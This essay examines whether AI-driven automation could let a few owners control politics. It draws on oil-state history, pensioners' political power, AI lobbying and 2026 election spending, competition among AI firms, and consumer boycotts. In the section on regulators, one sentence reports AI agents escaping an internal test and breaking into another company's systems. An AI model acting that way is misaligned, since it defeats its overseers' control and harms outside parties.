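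Only about 80,000 of Iran's 3.5 million workers had jobs in the oil industry, or about twice that many counting subcontractors' staff, according to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Jafari describes how the strikes spread from the Tehran refinery to the southern oilfields. The strikers' early demands included an end to martial law and to discrimination at work, and by December 1978 they were demanding that the shah leave. Soldiers forced some of them to work at bayonet point. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 workers resigned. By early January 1979, Iran was producing only about a quarter of the fuel it needed at home in winter. The army, the ministries and ordinary households all ran short, which made it obvious to everyone that the government was losing control.

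Iran's oil workers resembled the five engineers whose walkout would cost a company as much as a walkout by a hundred. Their strikes also deprived the state of its export income, so its reliance on oil made it more vulnerable to a small group of employees. In *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019), Jafari argues against Mitchell that oil's physical properties did not prevent workers from mobilising, and that organisation and ideology also mattered. Mitchell himself describes effective oil strikes. In 1948, Iraqi workers shut down a vital pumping station for two weeks, until the company surrounded it with machine guns and cut off their food. Thirty years later, Iran's oil workers had the support of a revolution and faced a government already struggling to keep order.

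The strikers helped bring down the shah, but they did not keep their leverage or choose who ruled next. Each workplace had a strike committee, but no national body could speak for them all. In late December, Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, set up a committee to coordinate the strikes, and by the end of January it ran almost the whole oil industry. Jafari argues in *Centrality of class independence* that without this control over oil, Khomeini's revolutionary council would have lacked the authority to act as a rival government. The new regime later suppressed the councils through which workers had tried to manage their own workplaces.

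### Does oil protect dictators?

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. It is the nearest existing case of a government that can be rich without a productive population, which is why Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse". The usual explanation for the resource curse's political effects is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and buy support. Ross's 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

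By contrast, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had found in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that countries did not tend to become less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources. Oil states may differ from other countries in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil, such as a history of weak government, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. In many versions of their test, resources seemed to help democracy.

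Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, so data from most of the two centuries could show little about oil's effect. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms, just as prices soared. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. They did so about five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers.

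Even the later pattern may come largely from one region. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* argues that oil influenced which territories on the Arabian Peninsula became independent countries. The statistics therefore include the Gulf monarchies, a group of long-lived oil dictatorships, but omit comparable territories that never became countries. After correcting for this, the study finds that oil has a negligible effect on how long autocracies survive. Researchers have not settled whether oil money keeps dictators in power. If it does, the effect probably depends on the government getting the money, and it is clearest in countries that were already undemocratic.

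### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Rulers who don't need their people's work vary widely in how they treat them. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014 and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 and was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The two measures may cover slightly different ages, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

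Oil revenue alone did not lead Oman's government to spend generously on its people. Sultan Said, who ruled when exports began in the 1960s, spent 75 percent of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it had educated the people there. A rebellion broke out in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 and grew into a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. In 1970, after a second group attacked targets closer to the capital, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

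Qaboos and his British advisers believed that development would prevent a revolution. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept paying for the war, because there was enough oil money for both, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels.

To see whether this happened outside Oman, Eibl and Hertog compared countries where a movement had seriously threatened to take over the central government with similar countries where none had. In oil-rich countries that faced such a threat, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after it began, though the results for primary schools were mixed. They found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, which had less money to spend, or where rebels wanted to break away from the country. British influence makes Oman a special case,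 but the comparison suggests that rulers elsewhere reacted similarly.

Omanis therefore won schools and clinics despite having little labour to withhold, which counts against the prediction that people who lose their economic use will become poor by default. But they won them because some of them had taken up arms, and Qaboos remained an absolute ruler. Drago and Laine reply in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government can return to repression once a threat has passed, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make a successful revolt almost impossible. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful about the first point, arguing that welfare programmes tend to last, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to unite around.

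Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. When it found large amounts of oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, honest courts and a critical press. Other countries seem to fit this pattern. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies that may soon earn a great deal from AI.

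But Norway has never stopped depending on its workers. Drago and Laine call it a rentier state, yet by their own figure oil provides only about 30 percent of the government's revenue. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and about half of employees belong to a union. So Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle sudden wealth, but it can't show what happens when a democracy no longer needs its people's labour.

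Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer to that situation, since foreigners do most of the work there. Citizens live well, often on government salaries, but have little say over who rules them. The foreign workers are indispensable but have even less power, because they cannot vote and may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

### Pensioners and other people outside work

The influence of retired people in democracies is the best counterexample to the claim that political power depends on labour. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security, the American state pension, into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither voted on the plan. In 2024 the British government stopped paying a winter fuel allowance to about ten million pensioners, but it restored it for most of them the following year.

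Older Americans have political power that doesn't depend on employers needing their work. Much of it comes from voting and organisation. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25, and AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, has tens of millions of members. The law also helps, because pensions continue automatically unless a legislature changes them, and anyone who tries to cut them has to defend the cut in public.

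But pensioners also have allies who work. Employees expect to draw a pension themselves one day, and many would have to support their parents if the state did not. In 1995 French railway workers led weeks of strikes against changes to public-sector pensions, and the government withdrew the changes. Many pensioners also own homes or shares, and most people feel that pensioners earned their pensions through decades of work.

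People outside work who lack these advantages do worse. In 1996 the United States ended its guarantee of cash aid to poor families with children and replaced it with time-limited support. The number of families receiving aid fell by more than half within about five years, partly because jobs were plentiful. The parents could vote, but they were a small group with low turnout, and many working voters thought these parents should get jobs. The difference between the two groups suggests that the vote protects people best when they are numerous, organised and have the sympathy of others.

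After full automation, people living on transfer income (money from a government or fund that they do not have to work for) would be most of the electorate, unlike poor families in 1996. A party that proposed cutting their income would risk losing almost everybody's vote. Nobody could reasonably tell them to find a job, either. But no railway workers would be left to strike on their behalf, and the few owners paying for nearly everything would have a strong reason to resist.

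Pensioners show that a large group of voters can stay powerful for decades after its members stop working, at least while most other adults still work. No democracy has yet had to manage after most other adults stopped working too, so we can't tell from history whether votes and law would be enough on their own. They would probably protect people for a long time in a country with strong institutions, but much less reliably where rulers already ignore courts and elections.

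### Why oil is an imperfect guide to AI

Oil revenue can replace taxes, but even a very rich oil state still needs soldiers and officials to do its work. They can turn against their government, as some German troops did in 1918. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace many of them too. If they are right, a government with advanced AI could depend on its people far less than any oil state does. It would also have less reason to develop other industries, since AI, unlike oil, does not run out. In these respects, the comparison with oil may understate the risk.

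Oil states also sell most of what they produce to foreigners, so their own citizens can be poor without reducing the ruler's sales much. A company that sells to households in its own country may find it harder to ignore them.

Finally, this history is mostly about rulers, while the worry about automation is largely about companies. A company cannot grant or remove the vote, and it normally has to obey the government. Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil held back democracy in the decades when foreign companies took most of the profits. This is mildly reassuring about rich companies, though those companies did have political influence and could get a powerful government to act for them. In Mitchell's account, when Syria's parliament refused to approve the terms of an American pipeline, the oil companies had the CIA organise a coup, and the new military government suspended parliament and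 completed the deal.

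## How could companies that need few workers come to control policy?

Company owners who want a law changed have to persuade a government. Those who employ thousands of people often succeed already, but automation could make it easier. Owners would have more money for lobbying and campaigns, and the unions lobbying against them would be weaker. Governments would collect more of their revenue from a few companies and less from wages. They would also rely on those companies for economic growth and for the AI that officials use in their work.

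### More money and less opposition

A company that replaced 10,000 engineers costing $130,000 each, as in the earlier example, with AI costing $60,000 per engineer would save $700 million a year. That is about six times what the two main AI funding networks spent on the US midterm elections of November 2026.

Large companies could already afford to spend far more on politics than they do. In a 2003 article, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth. They concluded that contributions buy little influence, and that most donors give as a way of taking part in politics. If they are right, higher profits alone would not give companies much more control over policy.

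The loss of union opposition may matter more than companies' own political spending. In 2020 American unions reportedly spent about fifteen times as much on politics as the two AI networks did in 2026. If unions lost their dues, owners would gain a political advantage without spending more, much as Republicans did in counties where right-to-work laws had cut unions' income.

### A few large taxpayers

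In 2024 the US federal government got about 84 percent of its revenue from individual income tax and payroll taxes, most of it out of people's pay, and about 11 percent from corporate income tax. Automation would shrink the revenue from people's pay. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, includes an invented scenario in which AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032. She gives no data on how fast such a shift might happen. In an interview with the charity, she suggests that what matters may be how heavily a government depends on one source of revenue, since oil provides around 70 percent of government revenue in the Gulf states, more than twice its share in Norway.

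Ireland, which is still a healthy democracy, is a mild example of a state that depends on a few corporate taxpayers. Corporation tax provides roughly a quarter of its tax revenue, and ten corporate groups pay more than half of that tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The Irish government fought the order in court, apparently because it valued its reputation with foreign investors more than the money, and had to take the money after losing in the EU's highest court in 2024. Apple also employs thousands of people in Ireland, so the government had jobs to protect as well as revenue.

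Governments could find it harder to escape dependence on AI services than dependence on tax revenue. An army or a tax office can normally hire outside experts to check what it buys. But Hadshar points out that if one company's AI were far ahead of the rest, only that company's systems might be able to inspect its products.

### Why governments defer to business

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments in market economies defer to business even when no company lobbies them. Companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire, and voters punish a government when the economy does badly. Since officials cannot order a company to build a factory, they have to make building one attractive, and they learn to avoid policies that might put investors off. Lindblom later compared the market to a prison because the punishment for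 a reform is automatic, since managers who expect lower profits invest less without having to coordinate.

This theory does not easily explain why Congress passed sweeping laws on pollution and workplace safety around 1970. Many companies objected to the laws, and companies controlled investment then as much as ever. David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that business loses influence when the public takes prosperity for granted and regains it when people worry about the economy.

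Automation would change why governments fear losing investment. At present, voters feel a fall in investment largely through lost jobs. An automated corporation employs few people, so few voters would lose their jobs if it left. Data centres already need many builders but few permanent staff, so a town that turns one away gives up tax revenue but little employment.

A national government is in a weaker position than the town because it also wants the growth, the revenue from the whole industry and the AI itself. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for about 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. He added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. Amodei notes that this kind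 of growth comes from building data centres in the hope of future profits, and that AI's effect on productivity is not yet a large part of it.

He worries that the spending ties the interests of technology companies to those of the government. He sees signs of this in the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's support for "extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI". Lindblom's theory would predict that support even without lobbying. On balance, automation probably weakens Lindblom's mechanism for a town but strengthens it for a national government, at least while a few companies account for so much of the country's growth.

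### What AI companies have spent

AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly from almost nothing. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Apple still spent more that quarter, at $3.1 million, and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). AARP, the lobby for older Americans, spent $3.9 million in one quarter of 2023, more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined in their record quarter.

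PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the lobbying was as much about winning government support for AI as about deterring regulation. Anthropic's filing covers child safety online, export controls and a bill to make data-centre companies bear electricity costs that households now pay. A list of topics does not show whether a company wanted stricter or looser rules.

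AI companies have not always got their way. They tried and failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt the spread of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. In September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reached an agreement at the White House that was more favourable to them. They promised to regulate themselves through internal controls, supervision by their boards and outside audits. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it.

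### The 2026 midterm elections

Two rival networks of political committees spent most of the money aimed specifically at AI policy in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports their spending and results, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) describes their donors.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
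|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half the money |
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, which makes its record look more impressive than it is. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

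Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, much less than the $15 million Public First spent to help him.

Elon Musk spent far more than either network. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that he put about $445 million into the elections, roughly half of it in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Republicans did badly almost everywhere that year, so his money may still have saved some seats. Even so, these results fit the view that campaign money buys less than donors hope.

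Money may work better in primaries, where few people vote and the winner often goes on to win a safe seat. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Money may also be more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. A federal bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, and most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators, so an industry that is content with the current rules needs only enough allies to block new ones.

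OpenAI's employees limited this spending more directly than voters did. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same amount again, but he dropped the second gift after many of his company's staff objected to the campaign against Bores. If OpenAI had been automated, it would have had hardly any employees to object.

### Fortunes compared with GDP

Musk's $445 million was about 0.06 percent of his fortune, using Amodei's estimate of $700 billion. For a household worth $200,000, the same share would be about $130. He could spend that much on every election for the rest of his life and barely notice, although the Texas results suggest he might not get much for it.

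Amodei's comparison with Rockefeller divides a fortune, which builds up over a lifetime, by GDP, which a country produces in a year. The resulting 2 percent is therefore not the share of America that Rockefeller owned. Amodei acknowledges this and uses the ratio because national wealth is harder to measure. The ratio is a reasonable way to compare two rich men a century apart, but it doesn't measure how much of the economy either of them controlled.

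Amodei also estimates how much larger such fortunes could become. He puts the total value of human labour at about $60 trillion a year. A company that sold AI labour at a fifth of the human price and won a quarter of the market would take in $3 trillion a year. He imagines AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses together taking in about that much and being worth $30 trillion. Someone who owned a tenth of them would have $3 trillion. That is about 10 percent of today's US output, five times the share that Rockefeller's fortune equalled in his day. The share would be lower if AI also made the economy much larger, as Amodei expects. Investors would pay $30 trillion only if they expected high profits, which competition might prevent.

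Wealthy people can also buy control over what others read. Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022, about a hundred times what he spent on the 2026 elections. The owner of a social network can influence what millions of people see for years, long after a campaign advertisement has stopped being useful.

### Elections that decide very little

Hadshar describes three economic routes by which power could become extremely concentrated. In the first, which follows Drago and Laine, governments that rely on taxes from AI companies lose their self-interested reason to look after citizens. In the second, one company or country outgrows the rest of the world. In the third, whoever leads in AI reaches space first and claims its resources. She calls all three speculative, and the third depends on whether anyone could defend such a claim.

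If a country or company already produced half of the world's output and grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would produce 99 percent of the total after only about 20 years. But no company is close to that size. Walmart, the largest by revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6 percent of world output. A country or company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would also have to keep its technology from spreading and give up some of the benefits of trade. A country would find this hard, and a company would have to do it under some government's laws.

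The first route is the most relevant to rich democracies, and it can happen while elections continue. In Hadshar's scenario for a future United States, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, and these systems favour candidates the companies like. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer voters the most generous payments. Voters, who are getting richer, accept this arrangement. Meanwhile, a few owners decide foreign policy and what the country invests in, and influence what people believe. Politics might also move so fast that elections every two or four years come too late to affect the important decisions.

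Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that unemployed and retired people can vote today and that democracies still represent their interests. She found it hard to believe that people would give up rights their ancestors had fought for. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote and that governments would probably redistribute some of the wealth. But like Brynjolfsson, she worried that people living on payments from the state would have no work to withhold. She added that AI might change people's beliefs, including about whether everyone should have a vote.

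Parts of this scenario already exist. Wealthy donors concentrate on primaries, and lobbyists help write laws. But in 2026 the parties did not simply nominate candidates the industry liked, and voters were not content. The scenario depends heavily on voters becoming too comfortable or too misinformed to object. Hadshar herself says she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI never improved beyond the systems available when she spoke.

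### What voters and regulators have done

NDTV Profit reports that in the November 2026 elections, 43 American cities voted to restrict data centre construction, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would now fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

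These votes are good evidence that people can defeat rich companies on a question they understand and care about. They are weaker evidence that people can control the industry because, according to HR NEWS, opponents were mostly worried about their electricity bills. A town can refuse a building, but it can't decide who owns the AI that would have run there, and the company can try the next county. Similarly, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that a few very large electricity customers can influence what a region builds for its grid and still go elsewhere.

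Regulators have also begun to act. The US Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy. In one incident in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American inquiry suggests that a government may still confront companies whose investment it wants, but it is not yet clear whether the US government would impose a serious penalty.

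In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that ordinary political tools can deal with the loss of influence that critics fear. They propose a new legal form called the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. They write that if A-corps grew rich, people could still vote to tax them, bar AI from critical sectors or let only companies with a good safety record grow large. Taxes might even do less damage than they do now, since AI systems may not respond by working less to enjoy more leisure.

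This answers the fear that people would lose the legal means to control automated corporations, but not Hadshar's concern that they could keep those means and find that they no longer work. The 2026 elections support the more optimistic view for now, but most American adults still had jobs when they voted, and a new Congress has yet to pass laws in response to their anger.

### Does competition among owners protect everyone else?

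No single owner could dictate terms to a government if several companies sold equally good AI, but some legal scholars doubt that such competition will last. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman (2024), warns that parts of the industry are already monopolies or close to it. Narechania has also argued that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Training a leading model is expensive but answering each additional question is cheap, so the largest company could undercut its rivals.

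Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs should be compared with the size of the market. OpenAI spent roughly $100 million to train GPT-4 and perhaps $1 billion on GPT-5, but it expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Competitors can also catch up cheaply. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model, but others can now use that research too. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. They also doubt that having more users gives a company a lasting lead, because developers now improve models mainly by training them on hard problems whose answers a computer can check.

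When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text). In August, it charged $1.25 per million for GPT-5, a better model.

Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year by 2045 and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 percent, about the same as an American grocery chain's, so each earns $100 billion. Most of the benefit goes to other people, and inequality may fall. Goldstein and Salib still describe these companies as "immensely powerful", and they concede that the gains might not reach ordinary people, because a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chipmaker, could take them.

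Their analysis deliberately leaves out the markets for chips and cloud computing, a large omission if the question is who holds power. As Marciniak argues, customers can have a choice of several AI models that all depend on a single cloud provider or chip supplier. The owners of that infrastructure can then set terms for everyone else, such as which uses to allow and whose account to close.

Even complete competition would protect people mainly as customers. When companies need workers, competition also helps employees, because rival employers bid for them. Automated corporations would bid for chips and electricity instead. Cotton planters in the American South competed with one another, but this did not protect the enslaved people who worked their land.

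Competition also gives owners a reason to fight rules that would cost them money. In Goldstein and Salib's future, a new tax of 1 percent of revenue would wipe out a company's profit if only that company had to pay it. If its rivals paid too, they could all raise prices. Companies might therefore accept a rule that bound everyone but fight hard against one that applied in a single state or country. They would then have reason to lobby for national or international rules, which they might try to write themselves. In 2026 OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection that would let competitors share information. Companies may need this protection to warn each other about security threats, but it could also help them act together.

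Owners do disagree in public, which can help everyone else. Public First could outspend Leading the Future because Anthropic wanted stricter rules than OpenAI's president did. If one person had owned both companies, voters who favoured regulation would not have had this rich ally. Such an ally might be harder to find, though not impossible, when all owners stand to lose, as with a heavy tax on AI profits. Amodei has called for higher taxes on the rich and has suggested that governments could tax AI companies in particular. But people who rely on disagreement among owners cannot create it when they need it.

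The more dependable benefit of competition probably goes to governments. A government that can buy equally good AI elsewhere can fine a supplier or halt a product without severely disrupting its own work. When the United States acted against Anthropic's model in June 2026, it could turn to other American companies. This protects the public only if the government is willing to use this freedom for the public's benefit.

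## How much can the public restrain a company by refusing to buy?

A household can switch suppliers, but losing one household barely affects a large company. A boycott works only if many people stop buying at once and withhold enough money that the company would rather concede. If companies automate, refusing to buy would be the main economic leverage that people without jobs still had over them.

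### What a boycott costs

The revenue a company loses depends on how much of it comes from households, and on how many of those households object, join in and cut their spending:

*lost revenue = total revenue × household share × objectors' share of household revenue × fraction who join × cut in their spending*

Suppose a company takes in $100 billion a year, 60 percent of it from households, and half of that household revenue comes from people who object to one of its policies. If 10 percent of the objectors join a boycott and halve their spending, the company loses $1.5 billion in revenue. If households supplied only 20 percent of revenue, and objectors a fifth of that, a boycott with the same participation rate and spending cuts would cost the company $0.2 billion.

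How much people cut their spending with a company depends mostly on what else they can buy. A shopper can give up one brand of beans if another is as good, but a household with only one electricity supplier can only use less.

Management would compare the lost profit with what the disputed policy earns. If the company saves 40 cents in costs on every dollar of lost sales, the larger boycott reduces its profit by $900 million a year and the smaller one by $120 million. If the policy is a face-recognition contract that earns $500 million a year in profit, the larger boycott would cost the company more than the contract earns, provided people kept it up. Under the smaller boycott, the company would still come out $380 million a year ahead by keeping the contract.

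### Goya, Bud Light and Tesla

The formula leaves out people who buy more because they like what the company did. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin American food brand, praised President Trump, and calls for a boycott soon outnumbered messages of support on social media. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, used household purchase records to track Goya's sales, which rose by 22 percent. Sales rose by 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties and did not fall sharply in heavily Democratic ones. Latino shoppers, the brand's core customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases. The increase disappeared within three weeks, perhaps because buyers already had as much as they needed.

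In April 2023 conservatives began to boycott Bud Light after Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, promoted it, and US sales fell by roughly a quarter. Many of the people who objected had been drinking it and could switch to another light beer at about the same price. Harvard Business Review reports that the drop in sales in Democratic counties grew over time, probably because shops and distributors gave the beer less space. A boycott can therefore reduce sales even among people who don't support it, if it lasts long enough for retailers to react.

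The largest measured loss is Tesla's, although many of those who stopped buying its cars may not have thought of themselves as boycotters. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many US sales the company lost after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and became more openly partisan. The four Yale economists had monthly county registrations of new electric and hybrid cars but not each buyer's politics, so they compared counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Tesla's ageing models should not distort this comparison if they put off Democrats and Republicans equally.

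Before October 2022, Tesla was gaining ground in Democratic areas. The economists compared a hypothetical county where everybody votes Democratic with one where everybody votes Republican. The gap between their monthly Tesla purchases had been widening each month by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles, but after that October it narrowed by about 0.05 a month. If the old trend would otherwise have continued, Musk's politics changed it by 0.2 cars a month, so after 30 months the Democratic county was buying about six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than it would have.

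This method puts Tesla's lost sales nationwide at about 1 million by April 2025. A second method, which compares Teslas with other electric cars and hybrids and does not assume a steady trend, puts them at 1.26 million. Without the effect, Tesla would have sold 67 to 83 percent more cars. Rivals gained almost exactly as many sales as Tesla lost.

Industry analysts doubted the size of the effect, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla's US sales peaked at about 671,000 in 2023, and the higher estimate implies that it could have sold about 1.1 million a year. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced that many. Democratic counties also had more early Tesla owners, and if some of them simply wanted a different make for their next electric car, both methods would count that as a reaction to Musk. The direction of the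 effect is much more certain than its size. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28 percent in 2021 to 92 percent in March 2025.

Even so, losing these customers did not keep Musk out of politics. He left the Trump administration in May 2025, soon after Tesla reported a 71 percent fall in quarterly profit, but his post was always temporary. The lost car sales put little pressure on him because investors expected Tesla to make money from driverless cars and robots, and largely for that reason its share price had reached a record by the end of the year. Musk went on to spend heavily on the 2026 midterm elections.

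### Why bad publicity matters more than lost sales

The Tesla and Bud Light boycotts are unusual. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," Brayden King, a professor of management, says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*. Shoppers tend to buy out of habit, and some boycotters, such as animal-rights activists boycotting KFC, may never have been customers. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King says consumers have "an empowered voice but weak behavioral will".

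Companies often give in to boycotts. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001 the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would increase its spending with minority businesses by 35 percent. The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because researchers find boycotts through newspapers and miss the unreported ones.

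King argues that boycotts can influence companies because bad publicity threatens their reputations. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. His 2011 study of US boycotts from 1990 to 2005 found that when activists announced a boycott, the target's share price fell by an average of 0.46 percent relative to its expected level. That would be $920 million for a company worth $200 billion. Each earlier newspaper article about a boycott deepened the fall on a new day of coverage by about 0.6 percentage points.

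A company can also try to repair its image without conceding anything. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted companies advertise their good deeds, which dilutes the accusation without answering it. In 1990, after a Christian group objected to the television programmes that Burger King sponsored, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". A company can also wait for the public to lose interest. King suggested in 2017 that there were so many boycotts that the public might not pay attention to any of them for long.

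Boycotts also seem to restrain companies in politics. Targeted companies tend to contribute less to campaigns, and politicians return a larger share of those contributions. Politicians may not want to be associated with a disgraced company, even if its sales are fine.

It is less clear how well this would work against an automated corporation. Companies protect their reputation partly because they need to recruit and keep employees. Kellogg Insight notes that Apple's opposition to a North Carolina law also showed its employees what kind of company they worked for. A company with hardly any staff might worry less about being an embarrassing place to work. King also found that larger companies suffered bigger falls in their share price, but he measured size by the number of employees. A rich company with few employees might attract less attention, or it might be famous enough to attract it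 anyway. Companies with plenty of spare cash suffered smaller falls, so boycotts may do less damage if automation makes companies more profitable.

A falling share price is also less of a threat to executives whom shareholders cannot dismiss. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and his six co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes after Anthropic lists its shares. They might still care about the share price, since much of their wealth will depend on it, but they could ignore other shareholders who wanted them to give in.

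### Boycotts compared with strikes

A few workers can do as much damage to a company as a far larger number of customers. The five indispensable engineers in the earlier example could cost their company $7 million a year by leaving. Customers would have to withhold at least 35 percent of its $20 million revenue to do the same damage.

Strikers also find it easier than boycotters to keep one another in line. They know their colleagues, and anyone who goes back to work has to walk past them. Few people check what their neighbours buy, so someone who supports a boycott can quietly keep buying from the company.

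A boycott can last much longer than a strike, however, because boycotters don't lose any pay. Someone who buys a different car gives up very little and can make the same choice years later. Tesla's losses were still growing after 30 months, and almost no strike could last that long.

Many boycotts have no one who can state the demands, sign an agreement and call off the action, as a union can in a strike. In a survey reported by Raconteur (2025), boycotters mostly wanted to draw attention to an issue, change a policy or damage a company's reputation. Fewer than one in six wanted shareholders to lose money. A company facing several demands may not know which concession would bring customers back, and may reasonably suspect that none would. When Bud Light's owner tried to distance itself from Mulvaney, it angered gay-rights groups and did not win back the conservatives who had stopped buying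 the beer.

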